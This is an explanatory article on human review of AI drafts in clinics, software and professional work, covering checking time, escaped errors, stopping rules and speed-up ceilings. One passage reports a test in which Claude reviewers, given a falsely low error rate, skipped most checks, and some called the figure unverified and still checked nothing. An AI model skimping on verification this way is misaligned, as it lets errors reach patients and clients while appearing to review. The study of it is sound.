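# Human checking of AI suggestions: reviewer workload, protected time and rules for pausing an AI-assisted workflow

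## How an AI-assisted workflow with human checking is organised

In human checking of AI suggestions, an AI system produces a first version of something and a person decides whether anyone may use it. Hospitals work this way with clinic letters and discharge notes, software firms with code, and insurers with claims. An *AI suggestion* is any draft, label, alert or recommendation that a person must accept, change or reject before it takes effect. The *reviewer* is the person who checks AI suggestions and is accountable for what the organisation releases.

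Much of the recent evidence concerns ambient scribes, products that record a medical consultation and turn the speech into a draft note or letter. The steps are much the same for a legal file or a block of code, but a letter is easy to follow from start to finish, and an invented clinic that sends letters to patients supplies the numbers. Its inputs are these:

| Input for the invented clinic | Value |
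|---|---|
| Letters sent | 120 a day |
| Writing a letter unaided | 12 minutes |
| Instructing the AI system | 1 minute per letter |
| Checking a draft | 4 minutes per letter |
| Drafts that need repair | 15% |
| Repairing one of those drafts | 8 minutes |

These figures do not come from a real clinic, though the checking time is plausible. In *For the record*, a review of 57 studies of AI-assisted clinical documentation, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note in simulation, which presumably includes both reading and correcting it.

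### From request to release

The work starts when someone tells the AI system what to produce. In the invented clinic, a clinician spends a minute opening the right record and saying who the letter is for. With an ambient scribe, the instruction is mostly the consultation itself, which speech-recognition software turns into a transcript. Errors can enter before drafting begins. O´Kane and colleagues describe a product that transcribed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes. Speech recognisers also drop or garble replies like "mm-hm", which may be the only yes a patient gives. These errors are awkward later because the draft can agree perfectly with the transcript and still be wrong about the patient.

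AI drafting takes almost no staff time, but many of the errors originate at this step. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a procurement test in which the province's purchasing agency gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations. All 20 products that the agency later approved made mistakes. Nine fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings. Two recordings are too few to give an error rate. Among the studies that O´Kane and colleagues reviewed, 1.47% of note sentences contained fabricated content, and 3.45% of transcript sentences contained something that the note left out. Of the fabricated sentences, 44% were serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment if nobody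 corrected them. Because a letter has many sentences, the share of letters with an error is likely to be higher than these per-sentence rates.

The reviewer then reads the draft and compares it with its sources. *Checking time* is the minutes spent on both, excluding any correction. Comparing matters more than reading because a wrong sentence can look normal. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes a test result that read "null demyelination". A scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had nerve damage. Only the original result shows the error. Omissions are harder still to catch, since the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

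Human review catches many errors, but how many depends on the reviewer. O'Kane and colleagues report that review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians edited the same 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. All but the least experienced physician removed the false entry.

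Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of such workflows, write the probability that an error survives *r* hours of review as

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the probability of an error with no review at all, κ is the reviewer's skill at verifying, and p∞ is the probability that remains however long the review lasts. On this curve the first minutes of checking remove the most risk and each further minute removes less. The curve is an assumption and they do not fit it to data, but the p∞ term has an obvious real counterpart: a draft that faithfully repeats a faulty transcript will pass any comparison with that transcript.

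After the check, the reviewer accepts the draft, repairs it or rejects it. Accepting it takes no more time. *Repair time* is the minutes spent correcting or redoing a suggestion that the reviewer has found to be wrong, including rewriting a rejected letter by hand. Some repairs are small. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians changing names, doses and details of tests, moving text to the right heading and cutting boilerplate. Other repairs require someone to go back to the records. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* recounts an online discussion that a rehabilitation clinician began after receiving a well-written AI discharge summary. The summary listed the drugs that the hospital had started but omitted the reasons for choosing them, which could not be recovered by editing the text.

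An error can also get through after a reviewer has spotted it, while it is being corrected. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a London man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI summary in his record instead listed probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and gave the hospital's location as "Health City". A health service representative told Nolan that the staff member who checked the summary had spotted the mistake and started a corrected version, but was distracted and saved the original.

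*Checking load* is the total checking and repair time that a workflow requires in a given period, such as a day. It excludes the minute spent on instruction. *Utilisation* is checking load divided by the reviewer time available in that period.

Release, when someone signs, sends or files the result, takes seconds. In its *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of the state's policy on AI use, the State of Oregon asks agencies to specify what a reviewer must check, who may check it and who gives final approval. In many cases it accepts an ordinary signature or a closed ticket as the record of review. Ontario has even less evidence of review. Doctors there have guidelines on reviewing AI notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that they did not have to confirm in the software that they had reviewed them, and recommended that vendors build in such a confirmation.

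Some tools can send out their output without any human review. The Auditor General of Ontario also reports that in September 2024 an unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information at a hospital meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A *breach* is an event that breaks a limit fixed in advance, such as a serious error that gets past review, a privacy disclosure or a release without review. The Ontario incident was both a privacy disclosure and a release without review.

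An *escaped error* is an error that the reviewer misses and that reaches the person who uses the output. Other people then spend time dealing with it. The London patient worried for an evening, and a nurse went through his history with him at a blood test he had booked for something else. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, describes several patients who found mistakes that a professional had missed. These patients chose to come forward, so their stories show that errors escape, but not how often.

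Measuring how often errors get past the reviewer requires an *audit*, a second, independent check of a sample of released work. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks for ongoing audits of clinical documentation, which take up another qualified person's time. A log of who reviewed what, which the State of Oregon suggests where appropriate, shows that reviews took place, but not whether they were any good. The study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* sorts errors into seven categories fixed before the work starts, which is good practice for any audit. But the treating physician fills in the error form while validating the draft, so the form leaves out any errors the physician missed.

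### Why organisations require the check

Besides the error figures, the law is a reason for human checking, and it would remain one even if the drafts got much better. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, point out that the law treats an AI tool as property, which cannot owe anyone a duty, so organisations need a person with the authority to overturn its output. NHS England calls liability for AI products largely uncharted, with little case law, but warns that it may fall on the hospital trust or practice where no other party clearly bears it. The provider's duty of care to the patient is non-delegable, meaning that the provider cannot hand it to a supplier.

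Individual clinicians keep full responsibility for the accuracy of records and must check and correct an ambient scribe's output before it enters them, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). MDDUS, a medical defence organisation, similarly states in *AI in the NHS must support doctors* that accountability for discharge summaries rests with the clinician whose name is on the record. Patients also seem to want professionals to check AI output. In a poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England, 69% said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content.

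A duty to check everything does not shrink as the error rate falls. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to review 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with chronic illnesses. The physicians changed only about 8% of the content and found no safety-critical problems, but they still felt bound to verify everything and rated the effort as no lower than writing the reports themselves. This is weak evidence about time, because the study had only three physicians and relied on their ratings instead of timing them. Still, it makes it doubtful that better drafts alone will shorten the check.

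In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) acknowledges that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but calls the arrangement flawed because it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It also assumes that people already at the limits of their time and attention can reliably catch a complex system's mistakes. This objection seems right as far as it goes. Naming a reviewer settles who answers for an error, but catching the error depends on time, sources and skill, which a rule that merely requires review does not provide.

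### What a pilot misses when it times only the drafting

A pilot that compares the minutes needed to produce a draft with the minutes needed to write a letter leaves out most of the steps above. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts two ways of measuring time saved. On the "stopwatch" view, time saved is whatever the clock records. On the "ledger" view, it is the difference between two whole workflows, each followed until someone uses the result, and it is read alongside the errors that each workflow lets through. Suppose two analysts get the same AI-drafted brief, which contains two wrong figures and would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts it after reading it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time on the stopwatch view but leaves both errors for someone else to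 find.

When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of AI models on professional tasks, it said that models could do the work roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo observes that this figure includes only the time the model runs. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to complete a task and 109 minutes to review an output. If someone reviews every output at that pace, even a model that answers instantly and never makes mistakes can speed up the work by at most about 3.7 times.

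Pilots miss this partly because the work shifts from the person drafting a document to the person reviewing it. Tate and Yang write that the drafter used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer about 20%, but that with generative AI the drafter does less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%. These proportions are rough and come from an account that draws on an industry panel, but a survey of drafters' satisfaction would not detect such a shift. The extra work can also come late. Bartolucci and Vivo count the human time for an AI-assisted task as the review plus the later work of correcting any errors it missed. NHS England limits pilots of scribes to four months, so a correction that comes back in the sixth month will not appear in the results.

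A fair pilot therefore has an *AI arm*, in which staff work with AI suggestions, and a *comparison arm*, in which staff do the same work without them. Lijo recommends timing both arms up to the finished product and auditing both, with auditors who do not know which arm a piece came from. The comparison arm needs auditing because people writing unaided also make mistakes, and only the difference between the arms should be attributed to the AI. The order of work matters too. Song and colleagues had their physicians write all 50 notes by hand and then, after an hour's break, work on the same cases again using AI drafts. Any speed gained the second time may come partly from already knowing the cases.

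After the pilot ends, a service can keep doing some of its work without AI as a comparison. This lets it continue measuring the net saving and keeps staff in practice at the unaided method, which they will need if the AI-assisted work has to stop.

### Pauses and stopping rules

A *pause* is a temporary halt of the AI arm. Work moves to a fallback method until the service meets conditions for restarting. In the invented clinic, clinicians go back to writing each letter themselves, which takes 12 minutes per letter, and patients still get their letters. Permanent withdrawal, by contrast, has no restart conditions and usually means ending a contract and permanently reassigning people.

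Pausing an AI tool requires less evidence than withdrawing it. A clinic can reasonably pause a tool on a suspicion, such as after two similar drug errors in a week, because it can reverse the pause if the errors turn out to be unrelated. Withdrawal requires a settled view that the tool is not worth having. Where staff have no way to pause the tool, every worrying audit result leads to an argument about whether to give it up, which people will tend to put off.

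A *stopping rule* is a condition, written before the work starts, under which the AI arm must halt. One for the invented clinic might be that the AI arm halts the same day if any letter goes out without review. The State of Oregon links its policy to a US government risk framework that calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate an AI system whose results do not match its intended use. Someone still has to specify when to use those mechanisms.

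Without a stopping rule, a manager decides on the day whether to pause the workflow. Even a manager who knows the service well will be under pressure to continue, because letters are waiting to be sent and a saving may already have been promised to the board. One embarrassing but harmless mistake can also lead to a halt that the audit figures would not support. A stopping rule still rests on judgement, but people exercise it earlier, before anyone knows whose letter went wrong or how long the queue is. The rule prevents the manager from continuing past the limit, but the manager should remain free to pause for a reason nobody foresaw, and must pause where the law requires it.

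## How checking time reduces the expected saving

An AI suggestion saves the time that the work would have taken without it, minus everything that people spend on it instead:

saving per item = unaided time − (instruction + waiting + checking + error rate × repair time)

The error rate here is the share of drafts in which the reviewer finds something to correct. Waiting time counts only if the person cannot do anything else while waiting, and for a letter this time is close to zero.

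A manager at the invented clinic who times only the drafting will compare 12 minutes of writing with one minute of instruction and expect to save 11 minutes a letter. Over 120 letters, that is 22 hours of staff time a day. The formula also subtracts four minutes of checking and an average of 1.2 minutes of repair (eight minutes on 15% of drafts), which leaves 5.8 minutes a letter, or 11.6 hours a day. This is still a large saving, but a manager who has already promised 22 hours to other work will be short by the clinic's checking load, 10.4 hours a day.

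The saving disappears when checking takes 9.8 minutes a letter (12 − 1 − 1.2). The clinic's average checking time is well below that, but checking a draft about a patient with a dozen medicines and three recent hospital stays could easily take ten minutes. Such a letter also takes longer to write by hand, so the clinic would have to time both the checking and the writing before deciding which letters the AI should draft.

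Checking time has a large effect on the expected saving because every draft must be checked, whether or not it contains mistakes. If the AI system stopped making mistakes and nothing else changed, the clinic would save another 1.2 minutes a letter. Cutting the check from four minutes to three would save nearly as much. With a four-minute check, the saving would not disappear until 87.5% of drafts needed repair.

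False alarms also take time, since a reviewer who wrongly suspects a correct sentence still has to check the record. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-benefit payments, assumes that staff spend five minutes on each AI flag, whether or not the flag is right. Raising that to ten minutes doubles the cost of the method that relies only on AI flags, and staff correct no more errors.

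Comparisons that omit checking can overstate the saving by more than the clinic's did. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested AI agents on auditors' working papers. The median agent finished in 7 to 12 minutes, while the estimates for an auditor doing the same tasks ranged from two to 12 hours. The paper cautions that these estimates exclude senior review and corrective rework, so they do not show that using an agent would save that much time in practice.

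The estimated saving also depends on how a service averages its results. Suppose AI help turns a six-minute letter into nine minutes of work and a 30-minute letter into 18. The average of the two percentage changes is a 5% slowdown, but the total falls from 36 minutes to 27, a saving of 25%. Lijo recommends comparing total minutes, because a manager wants to know how many hours the service has freed. Data from a trial with software developers by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, give a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method.

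### What an escaped error costs

So far the formula counts only the errors that the reviewer finds. Nobody can say in advance how much time other people will lose to an error that escapes review, so Lijo calculates the loss per escaped error at which the decision would change. This *break-even defect cost* is the minutes saved per item divided by the extra escaped errors per item, which is the rate in the AI arm minus the rate in the comparison arm.

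Suppose auditors find three more letters with an error per 100 in the invented clinic's AI arm than in its comparison arm. The saving of 5.8 minutes per letter is cancelled out if each extra error takes 5.8 ÷ 0.03, or about 193 minutes, to fix. If a typical missed error takes an hour to fix, including phone calls and a corrected letter, the clinic still saves four minutes per letter. If it takes ten hours, the clinic loses 12.2 minutes per letter, even though every clinician who uses the tool finishes sooner.

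Lijo applies the same calculation to a published experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so the AI was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in under 47 minutes. That is not much longer than solving the whole problem by hand, and probably few errors in work for consulting clients could be put right that quickly.

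No break-even calculation is needed if a tool is both faster and more accurate, or both slower and less accurate. If it is slower but more accurate, it is worth using only if errors cost more than the break-even figure.

The result depends on how many errors the audit finds. If the clinic's auditors miss half the errors in both arms, they will measure 1.5 extra errors per 100 letters instead of three, and the break-even will come out at 387 minutes. An audit that misses errors evenly therefore makes the tool look better than it is. The calculation also leaves out harm that is hard to measure in minutes, such as the London patient's evening of worry. A clinic should not offset sending out a wrong dose against minutes saved elsewhere, so serious errors need a separate limit.

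### The ceiling on any speed-up

If someone checks every item, the work takes at least as long as instruction, waiting and checking combined. The largest possible speed-up is therefore the unaided time divided by that total. For the invented clinic, this is 12 ÷ 5, or 2.4 times, even with flawless drafts. With the repairs the drafts currently need, the speed-up is 1.9 times, whereas timing only the drafting would suggest 12 times. Lijo points out that this limit is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

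GDPval, OpenAI's test on professional tasks, supplies real figures for the same calculation. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, consider an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it and, if it is not good enough, does the whole task by hand. On the 220 public tasks, GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes for a draft, against the expert's 404 minutes of work and 109 of review, and its draft wins against an expert's own work 39% of the time. The expected time is then

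4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which makes the expert 1.12 times faster. They also calculate what happens if the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, drafting only | One draft, then redo | Repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
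| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Ranking these models by drafting time alone gives exactly the reverse of their order when review and rework are included. GPT-4o drafts fastest, but an expert who reviewed its work and redid the failures would take longer than one who worked without it.

The figure of 1.12 assumes that an expert throws away every losing draft and starts again. Lijo instead lets the time spent fixing a losing draft range from zero to a full redo, which gives a speed-up of 1.12 to 3.56 times. The true figure is probably above the bottom of this range. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts had to redo only that 29%, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times.

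Some of the inputs are uncertain. Experts reported their own working times, although other professionals checked them. The 109 minutes is how long graders took to judge a draft when they first saw the task, and someone preparing a document for release might need more or less time. The calculation also leaves out any review of the expert's own work, which would be common in practice, and the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

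GPT-5's successors do much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that the model wins or ties on 70.9% of the tasks and works at more than 11 times the speed of experts, which implies up to 37 minutes a draft. If review still takes 109 minutes, trying one draft and redoing the work where necessary gives a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The ceiling, if no draft needed redoing, is about 2.8 times. This is lower than GPT-5's ceiling because GPT-5.2 takes longer to draft, though an expert who does other work during the wait loses no time to this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* puts the share of wins and ties at 84.9%. If GPT-5.5's drafts take no longer than GPT-5.2's, the same calculation gives a speed-up of between 2 and 2.4 times.

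Those estimates combine new win rates with an old review time, and OpenAI's more recent launches do not update it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that GDPval was missing from the launch materials. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points on an internal successor to the test, but no review time. Until someone times reviewers again, the ceiling of about 3.7 times remains the safest figure, whichever model writes the draft.

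One newer study, *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), measured people working with AI on these tasks. It compared experts working alone with experts using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, and counted the time spent on setup, prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The experts with AI took about 23% less time, a speed-up of 1.3 times. Their work also seems to have been better, since an AI judge found that an AI system working alone matched it only about half as often as it matched the unaided experts' work. However, different people worked with and without AI, and the interval around the saving runs from 5% more time to 46% less. The result is consistent with the range that Lijo calculated, but also with no saving.

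### How long to check

The ceiling applies to a given checking time, but reviewers can choose how long to look. Lijo models how long a search is worth continuing, building on wartime research into searching for ships and submarines.

It starts with detection. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/t)

where t is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With t at five minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and 15 minutes finds 95%. This is the curve that Bartolucci and Vivo use, without their floor of errors that no amount of review removes.

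Next come the costs. An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes takes c minutes to deal with later, where c is larger than R. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the expected time per draft, apart from instruction and waiting, is

V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

The best checking time is the V that makes this total smallest. Each further minute of checking costs one minute. In return, it gives the reviewer a chance of finding an error and so saving c − R minutes. That chance is roughly the probability that an unfound error remains, divided by t. Checking is therefore worth continuing until the remaining probability has fallen to

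q† = t ÷ (c − R)

and the time it takes to get there is

best V = t × ln(q ÷ q†)

If the AI's error rate is below q† from the start, checking takes more time than it saves, so the reviewer should not check at all.

Lijo's example sets t at five minutes, repair at ten minutes and an escaped error at 600 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%. The formulas then give the following:

| AI error rate | Best checking time | Errors that escape |
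|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

The AI becomes 30 times more reliable between the first row and the fourth, but the finished work is no more accurate. The reviewer stops at the same remaining risk each time and reaches it sooner when the drafts are better. Each tenfold fall in the error rate removes 11.5 minutes of checking while the rate stays above q†. A better AI makes the finished work more accurate only once it is so reliable that nobody should be checking it.

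Making errors easier to find improves quality. If showing each sentence beside its source halved t to 2.5 minutes, q† would fall to 0.42%. At a 10% error rate, the best checking time would drop from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and reviewers would miss half as many errors. Under this model, a clinic choosing between a somewhat better drafting system and a much better checking screen should seriously consider the screen.

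In the model, the break-even defect cost also depends on how long reviewers check. Suppose that 18 in every 100 of the invented clinic's drafts contain an error, that its reviewers find 15 of them in four minutes of checking, and that clinicians writing unaided make no errors. Then t is about 2.2 minutes. With a defect cost of 193 minutes per escaped error, the clinic's net saving is zero, as before. At that defect cost, the best checking time is six minutes, which cuts escaped errors from three per 100 letters to 1.2. The net saving rises to 1.3 minutes a letter, although the apparent saving, timed by stopwatch, falls from 5.8 minutes to 3.6.

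### Where the result fails

Lijo's result assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that a repaired draft is sound. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's true error rate, never raises a false alarm, and sets the checking time in advance to minimise total minutes, including those that other people will spend later. The exponential curve also implies that a reviewer who has searched for ten minutes without success is no closer to finding the error than at the start. That might be true of someone glancing around a long record, but not of someone working down a list of nine figures.

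Lijo relaxes some of these assumptions. With detection curves of other shapes, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors changes as the AI improves. If the reviewer stops at the first error instead of reading to the end, better drafts lead to slightly worse output, with 0.60% of drafts going out with an error when the AI's error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%.

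The assumption that reviewers choose their own checking time seems the least realistic for a clinic. The physicians whom Zhang and colleagues studied felt they had to verify everything, however good the drafts were. If the invented clinic requires four minutes on every letter and the AI becomes ten times more reliable, escaped errors fall from three per 100 letters to 0.3, while the time saved rises only from 5.8 minutes to 6.9. This is the reverse of Lijo's result, because greater reliability mainly reduces errors and saves little extra time. Which result a service gets will depend on whether its reviewers may shorten the check.

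Errors that no check can find, such as those a draft copies from a faulty transcript, all escape in addition to the 0.85%. An AI system that made fewer transcription errors would make the letters more accurate immediately, whatever the reviewers did.

Reviewers may also weigh checking time against errors differently from the organisation. If a reviewer in Lijo's example bears only one of the ten hours lost to an escaped error, q† rises from 0.85% to 10%, and it makes sense for that reviewer not to check an AI that is wrong one time in ten. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which presents a closely related model, finds that handing work to AI can benefit the worker while harming the institution. It also finds that small changes in the worker's or the AI's ability can cause abrupt switches between doing the work by hand, delegating it with checks and delegating it without checks.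 Checking could therefore stop suddenly as the AI improves, rather than decline gradually as a manager might expect.

A reviewer who overestimates the AI's reliability will check for no longer than a well-informed reviewer and let through at least as many errors. This part of Lijo's argument holds for any detection curve. In the example with t at five minutes, a reviewer who underestimates a high error rate tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes a draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold loses only about seven minutes. A service that is unsure how good its AI system is should therefore assume that the system is worse than it looks.

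### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers. In each trial, a Claude model checked a one-page brief with nine figures, three for each of three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, which made a full check worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%.

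When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewers caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The early lookups found the most, as the model assumes. When the reviewers could choose how many figures to look up, they checked more as the stated error rate rose, but not gradually. In 96% of reviews they looked up either nothing or all nine figures. At a stated rate of 2%, three quarters checked nothing, and at 10% or more they all checked everything. This looks more like the abrupt switching in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* than the smooth curve in Lijo's model.

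The clearest result is that misplaced trust led reviewers to skip checks that would have saved more time than they took. Lijo gave the reviewers 40 briefs from a set with a 30% error rate. When the instructions stated the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Based on the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later damage. The reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked it up, so the whole loss came from skipped checks. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did little good. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewers called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

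Lijo's experiment tested one AI model, not people. The model did the arithmetic that its instructions set up, whereas a clinician has no set penalty for each error and may be checking the fortieth letter of the day. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that better drafts speed up the work before they reduce the errors left in it. Nine lookups found every planted error, so a reviewer who did them all had no remaining risk to weigh when deciding whether to stop. Testing that claim would require reviewers who face a search too long to finish, and several drafting systems with different error rates.

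## What studies find once checking is counted

Few studies measure every term in the net-saving formula. The best evidence comes from studies of software development and clinical note-writing, where the reported saving depends heavily on whose time the researchers measured and when they stopped measuring.

### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran in early 2025 and timed 16 developers on their own work. The developers had worked for an average of five years on large public software projects. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with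 the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the 19% figure is out of date. The trial is still useful for its detail on how developers spent their time. The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed 84 hours of video from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

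Checking and repair explain only part of the slowdown. If they took 9% of the time on every AI task, removing them would still have left the tasks about 8% slower than unaided ones (1.19 × 0.91 = 1.08). The true share was probably higher, because testing and debugging were labelled separately, and some of that time must have gone on checking whether the AI's code worked.

The trial also left out the time another developer typically spent reviewing each finished change. METR timed only the author, including any corrections the author made after the review. Relative to the expected length of the task, developers wrote 47% more lines of code when they could use AI, so the reviewer may well have had more to read.

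In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took 4% less time for the 47 new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

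METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly for reasons that suggest the real gain is larger. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made declining easier. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

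METR thinks, based on conversations with participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports the concern about missing tasks. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to hold back.

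A clinic that tests an AI tool only after staff have come to depend on it could have the same problem. Clinicians might keep their longest letters out of the comparison arm, which would make the test underestimate the time saved.

There is little randomised evidence on the newest coding tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that some earlier field experiments found no significant change in the number of pull requests developers merged, while one found a clear increase. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which other developers can inspect before someone merges it into the main version. The researchers followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 and found that those who adopted AI agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The engineers chose whether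 to adopt the tools, and the three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of one of the tools. The count also leaves out the time colleagues spent reviewing the extra changes.

### From code written to software released

AI tools can raise output at an early step much more than they raise finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer, raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases (packaged, numbered versions of a program that other people can use) by 20%. Autocomplete, an older tool that suggests code as the developer types, raised lines of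 code by 228% and releases by 10%.

The pattern is similar for developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, which work on a task without supervision:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
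| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a *weak-link* effect. Software passes through a series of steps, and extra output from one step is of little use unless the people at the next step can keep up. In their model, each step combines what comes from the step before with new human effort. A standard formula for such a combination is

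Y = (a × X⁻³ + (1 − a) × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the AI-assisted step, H is the human effort at the next step, and a is the weight on the first of these. The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of 0.25 for the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and at higher values more of one can make up for less of the other.

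Suppose, for illustration, that the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1. Doubling X then raises final output by 21%, and making X infinite raises it by 26%. This limit is similar to the ceiling on speed-ups in the previous section, except that here extra AI output can still replace a little of the human effort.

Most of the shrinkage comes before the pull request, where a 17-fold rise in lines of code has already become a 2.5-fold rise, so the table does not show that human review is the main limit. Some of this shrinkage may still be checking, because developers check AI code before they propose it. AI code may also be wordier, or developers may write more experiments and throw them away. After the pull request, people have to review the change, but they also have to decide which features belong together, test the whole program, write instructions and choose a release date.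 A team that releases a new version every month may keep to that schedule however much code goes into each version.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the shrinking gains, and the model would fit equally well whichever of these steps caused the delay. The study also has little direct data on quality and does not cover most software that companies write for internal use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and comparing them with people from a year earlier could mix the effect of AI with other changes on GitHub. The researchers tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI.

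Another bottleneck may come after release. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use. Faster checking would not increase use if few people want the extra apps.

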